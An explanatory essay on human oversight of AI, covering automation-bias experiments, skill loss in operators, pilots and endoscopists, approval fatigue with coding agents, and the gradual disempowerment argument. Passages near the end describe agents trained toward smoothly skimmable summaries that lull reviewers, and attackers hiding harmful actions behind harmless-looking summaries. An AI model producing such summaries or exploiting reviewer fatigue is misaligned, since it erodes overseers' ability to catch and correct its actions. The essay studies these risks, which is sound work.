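Many overseers do duller work than choosing between applicants, such as checking thousands of entries filled in by a computer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2,784-person experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Participants checked whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. They scored each participant on seven tables, and the AI's answer was wrong for four of them.

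Half of the participants only had to mark an answer as wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct figure. Those who had to type missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw figures (68% against 66%) but no different in the fuller statistical analysis. The extra work evidently discouraged both justified and mistaken disagreement. Many offices also make disagreeing more work than agreeing by asking staff to justify a decision only when they depart from the recommendation, as Kentucky did with its judges.

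Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor seeing the AI get the first three tables wrong had any effect. The second result is surprising, given how quickly people in other experiments lost confidence in a forecasting model. Participants caught 82% of errors that amounted to a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Reviewers who don't know the subject can still proofread, which an office may mistake for oversight.

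Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey, so participants can't have adjusted the views they reported to explain their answers. This is a correlation, but it is some of the better evidence that people's general opinion of machines affects how carefully they check a machine's output.

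Employers who hire sceptics to check an AI may get worse decisions if the AI is usually right, because sceptics may also change more correct answers. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 70% of errors but changes 30% of correct answers, while an enthusiast catches 60% and changes 20%. When four answers in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast about 69%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 79% of the time.

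In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. They still made less effort when the AI was confident.

None of this isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine, and neither do the trials with doctors, which never attributed the same wrong advice to a human. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teacher could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which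 made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). Without adjustment, it was about 14% larger. For the lenient mark, the remaining error was slightly smaller with the AI label, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

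The label made teachers slightly worse overseers, but only when the machine was strict. A general faith in machines should have made them less likely to correct lenient marks too. Teachers reported little such faith anyway. They averaged almost exactly zero on a scale from −5 to +5 when asked whether AI can grade fairly, and on balance they were unwilling to let it grade.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence is weak, since teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark. They also report that teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague in both cases, yet they attribute the extra deference to a higher opinion of the AI's ability. Ratings of the grader's fairness, which come closest to perceived objectivity, did not significantly explain why teachers let the harsh mark stand.

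The task was also unrealistically easy, and no real student's mark depended on it. But a harsh error matters more outside the laboratory, because it harms a student, claimant or defendant who may not be able to challenge it.

### Conditions that help overseers

There is only modest evidence that giving overseers more time improves their oversight. A ten-second limit made pathologists' worst mistakes larger but not more frequent. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues accounted for other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also wrongly changed more correct answers. Overseers surely need enough time to open the files they are checking, but institutions get little encouragement to provide it when the public considers a brief review fair enough.

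There is even less direct evidence about the effect of authority to refuse, since none of these experiments varied it. The best support is that ICE officers, who are less independent than bail judges, rejected fewer recommendations. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard the system's output, but it can't stop a manager from questioning an employee who does so often. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment seemed reluctant to risk displeasing their employers.

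There is better evidence that independent information helps reviewers. Facts from outside the system seem to have helped both the child-welfare workers who saw faulty risk scores and the few bail judges who outperformed their algorithm. A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs and answer has much less information for judging that answer.

More information doesn't always help, however. *Confirmation bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who have already seen the AI's answer may look only for evidence that supports it. Making their own decision before seeing the answer should prevent this, although it didn't help the doctors who listened to heart sounds.

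Warnings may help people notice that a system makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and it is easier to report noticing errors than to correct them. The professionals whom Gaudeul's team warned about discrimination did not change their behavior.

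An institution can test its overseers by planting errors in the AI output they review. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos without help and then again after seeing an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The unchanged scores matter as much as the false ones, because an institution can use them to measure how often reviewers make good output worse. The AI can also influence the answer key used to judge reviewers. A researcher in the study had consulted the AI's comments when deciding on the correct scores, so the team needed a second key based only on the experts' unaided ratings.

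An office that knows both rates can use the break-even rule to check whether its reviewers improve on the system. Measuring the rates takes a fair number of planted errors. For a reviewer who catches 40% of them, a test with 25 planted errors has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and a test with 100 has a margin of about 10.

Planting errors in an AI's output might improve overseers' attention as well as measure it. In a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone overseeing a good AI is also looking for something rare. Regularly planting errors would make mistakes less rare, but someone would have to remove them before they affected a real person. It is unknown whether this works for judges or benefits officials.

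Even the best reviewer cannot detect some faults by looking at single cases. Suppose a tool reduces the share of women whom a company shortlists from 50% to 45%, while the share of men stays at 50%. A recruiter who handles 20 women will shortlist nine instead of ten, and no individual file will look wrong. An auditor would need records of about 1,560 women and as many men to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Collecting those records is a job for the organisation or its regulator, and would be quite easy for either.

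The government scandals also suggest that individual oversight is not enough. A regulator, rather than the officials reading flagged files, found the discrimination in the Dutch risk model. In Australia, a tribunal member spotted the flaw in Robodebt from a single case, but that didn't stop the scheme. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Commission's experiment, likewise recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own performance.

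The case for such audits rests on arithmetic and past failures, because no one has randomly assigned agencies to be audited or not. An audit also helps only if someone is willing to act on it. The Post Office kept defending Horizon for years after its own accountants reported bugs.

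## How oversight could be lost over time

An audit can expose a bad system, but an institution can stop using it only if some of its staff can still do the work. Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, which is too short to show whether people keep that ability. A benefits officer may review a machine's recommendations every day for years, which could weaken her skill and attention. Meanwhile, her employer could reorganise the office so that it can't operate without the machine.

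### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why supervising a machine tends to make people worse at supervising it. She wrote about industrial control rooms, where designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as they could. The operators kept the jobs nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

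Automation makes it harder for a human operator to take over. Skills fade without use, so someone who once ran a plant well may control it like a beginner after years of only monitoring it. She takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs the most skill. She also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to develop that feel. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

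Operators also struggle to monitor an automated plant, because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can detect problems for them, but someone still has to notice when an alarm breaks. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject.

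These problems arise whatever the operator thinks of computers. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice on the job, but an employer who automated to save money may not want to pay for it. She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Institutions that plant errors to test their reviewers run a similar risk.

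### Skill loss in pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), a NASA study, linked automation to weaker thinking skills in pilots. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that they could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

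Casner's team suggested that pilots keep these mental skills better if they stay engaged while supervising the automation. Casner told Inside Science that more capable automation makes the problem worse because it pushes the pilot further from the task.

Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach manually, using only basic instrument readings. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots did worse, but they make only a few flights a month, so automation isn't the only reason they lack practice. The results on manual control may differ because a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate decline.

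For most human oversight, the loss of mental skills matters more than the loss of manual ones, since judges and benefits officers rely mainly on reasoning. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators, while few offices make staff practise deciding cases without the computer.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The equipment automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics began using it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

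Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The figure of "about 6%" in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from this study.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the doctors' use of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a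 colonoscopy.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors whose skills had already declined from using it. A change in the patients would explain the figure just as well, because it would lower the rate both with and without AI.

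There are other reasons for caution. The clinics that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which often happens when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

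| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a later rate anywhere from roughly 23% (a fall) to roughly 31% (a rise), so they don't rule out a moderate loss. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests they never came to depend on it.

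Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may look less carefully without it, then recover once it is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention, which is much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, so the question remains open.

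People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers did a basic programming task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Those who had used the assistant did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code, which someone overseeing an AI programmer has to do. The article also mentions accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

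### What people do with AI agents

An AI agent is a program that can answer questions and also take actions, such as editing files or running commands. Software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and the companies that sell agents can see how people supervise them over hundreds of sessions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users let Claude Code, the company's programming agent, act without asking permission. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it over 40% of the time.

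Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of continuous work), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of checking. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing. After she switches to automatic approval, she can stop it only by interrupting, so her interruptions could rise even if she were checking less. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

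People seem to supervise agents less closely on harder work. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

Those records show how often people step in, but not how many errors they miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

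The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. The apparent decline during a session may also be partly due to which testers got through 50 requests, since they may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic was also defending a decision to stop asking for permission by default. Even so, real developers would have to be several times as careful as the testers to catch most dangerous commands.

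Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most permission requests are probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If users approved commands because they thought the AI was rational, they should have approved its plans as readily. They seem to review decisions that need thought but stop checking repetitive requests.

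Anthropic's solution, auto mode, has a separate AI system review each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. On those figures, the change makes sense for routine work, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. But the company has handed AI part of the oversight as well as the work, and the reasons it gave were measured performance and convenience, not the machine's impartiality.

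### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to do her own job while judging each of the agent's actions, remembering its plan and reading text it produces faster than she can follow. After enough approval requests, she stops paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. Meanwhile, she gets less practice at the work, so she becomes less able to judge it even when she tries.

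Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the agent could change in response. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. Training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

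They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. This is a fair point about workload, but Anthropic's records suggest that experienced users find other ways to supervise, though nobody knows how well these work.

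Their remedies include planting errors, having people do some of the work without AI, rotating reviewers, and having reviewers check a finished batch of work instead of many separate requests. The much higher rejection rate for plans is some evidence for batch review. These remedies would take time and money, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

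Companies that sell agents acknowledge the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind has warned that attackers could deliberately cause approval fatigue, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

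### More accurate systems and more uncaught errors

An institution can adopt a more accurate system and still let more errors through. The number of uncaught errors is the number of decisions, times the share that are wrong, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. In this invented example, an office replaces its system with one that makes a fifth as many errors per decision, and uses it for ten times as many decisions:

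| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 900 |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 decisions | 10 | 9 |

Nine times as many people suffer from an uncaught error, although each person's risk is slightly lower. Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened to the other 90,000 people. If they would have waited years for a decision, the new system may well be an improvement. If the office would have left them alone, as the Australian welfare department mostly did before Robodebt, the 800 additional errors are harm with no offsetting benefit.

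Workload alone can account for the whole fall in the share of errors caught, even if no one becomes complacent. If the same staff review a random tenth of the decisions as carefully as before, they will catch 8% of all errors.

Weak checking does the most harm when the machine gets worse. If a faulty update raised the new system's error rate to 5%, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would let 1,000 through, while reviewers who catch 10% would let through 4,500. Before the update, the office might see no sign of trouble. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

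### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that many small changes of this kind could add up to an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future. This could happen without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

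The argument has roughly four premises when applied to decisions in courts, hospitals and public offices. People delegate more and more decisions to machines. They still nominally approve these decisions, which hides how much they have delegated. Human skills and alternatives to the machines then decline, and eventually going back becomes too difficult.

Delegation is clearly growing in software development. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule letting some commands run without asking, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. The evidence from other fields is much weaker. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation as basing an important decision on an AI's output with little checking or thought of one's own. They conclude that existing studies don't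 show this to be widespread, because most measure willingness to use AI or what people say they do.

People can hand decisions to an AI while still formally approving them, which makes the handover hard to see. The testers who approved nearly every dangerous command were formally in charge of the agent, and members of the public consider a court fairer when a judge has the final say, even after a very brief review. But people also hand over decisions openly. A developer who turns on auto mode knows that she is no longer approving each action.

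The evidence on skills is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian studies show. Even less is known about whether the alternatives, such as experienced staff, paper procedures and other suppliers, are disappearing.

Returning to human decisions is sometimes easy. The Norwegian doctors still found about as many polyps as before when they stopped using AI, but they had been doing colonoscopies themselves throughout. An office whose staff no longer decide cases would find it harder. Suppose it decides 100,000 cases a year by machine and keeps three people to review a tenth of them. If a human decision takes half an hour, having people decide every case would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 31 full-time staff. The office would have to recruit 28 people, with only three experienced colleagues to train them. Australia took years to abandon Robodebt, even though the scheme had a simple, visible flaw.

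### Competition and belief

The belief that machines are rational plays only a small part in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who give much more weight to competition and other incentives. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, even if the managers of both distrust AI. For example, Anthropic reports that business customers' developers submit about 25% more code changes for review when they use auto mode. More productive developers may have adopted it sooner, but a rival that sees the figure has a reason to adopt it too, even if its managers distrust AI.

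Teaching people about AI's limits would help a great deal to prevent the loss of oversight if mistaken beliefs were the main cause. But a manager under competitive pressure may understand those limits and still cut the time for review, so Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination as well as research.

Courts and welfare offices have no rivals to lose business to, so competition explains less about them. Their incentives come from budgets and politics, and the perception that a system is objective could matter more there because it makes a money-saving system easier to defend in public.

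### Reasons to doubt that oversight will disappear

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also need each step to lead to the next, and any step could fail. For example, a scandal might persuade a government to withdraw a system while it still has staff who can do the work.

The public's preference for human decisions about serious risks could also slow the loss of oversight. But if a brief human review is enough to satisfy people, that preference will do more to keep a human officially in charge than to preserve that person's influence over the decision. It also does little to restrain private companies whose customers never learn how the companies make decisions.

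Judges often override algorithmic tools, which is harder to reconcile with a steady slide into deference. Virginia's sentencing tool even lost influence over the years. But those judges had to hear each case anyway, and the tools gave them only a score or a recommendation. A judge who rejects a complete draft judgment has to write another, which is much more work than rejecting a score. Nobody yet knows whether judges will keep disagreeing as often when AI does more of the work.

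There are good reasons to use AI for many tasks. Flying became safer as automation spread, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that AI can give people access to expertise they could not otherwise afford. Some people would say that handing over decisions is sensible when machines make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people lose influence precisely because machines do the work well. Widespread use of one accurate model also creates a new risk, because a fault in a model that every office uses harms people everywhere at once, rather than only the people whose cases a single official handles.

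The most practical reply is that people can keep control of an institution without reviewing every decision. They can set the rules, audit samples and switch the system off if it fails. Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the new system's 100,000 decisions and recognise 80% of the errors they see. They would normally find about 8 errors, but about 40 after the faulty update, so they would know something was wrong.

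Auditing works only while the auditors can recognise errors. If they have lost skill and notice only one error in ten, they would find about one before the update and five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. An institution that relies on audits therefore has to pay some people to decide cases without the machine, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of every shift.
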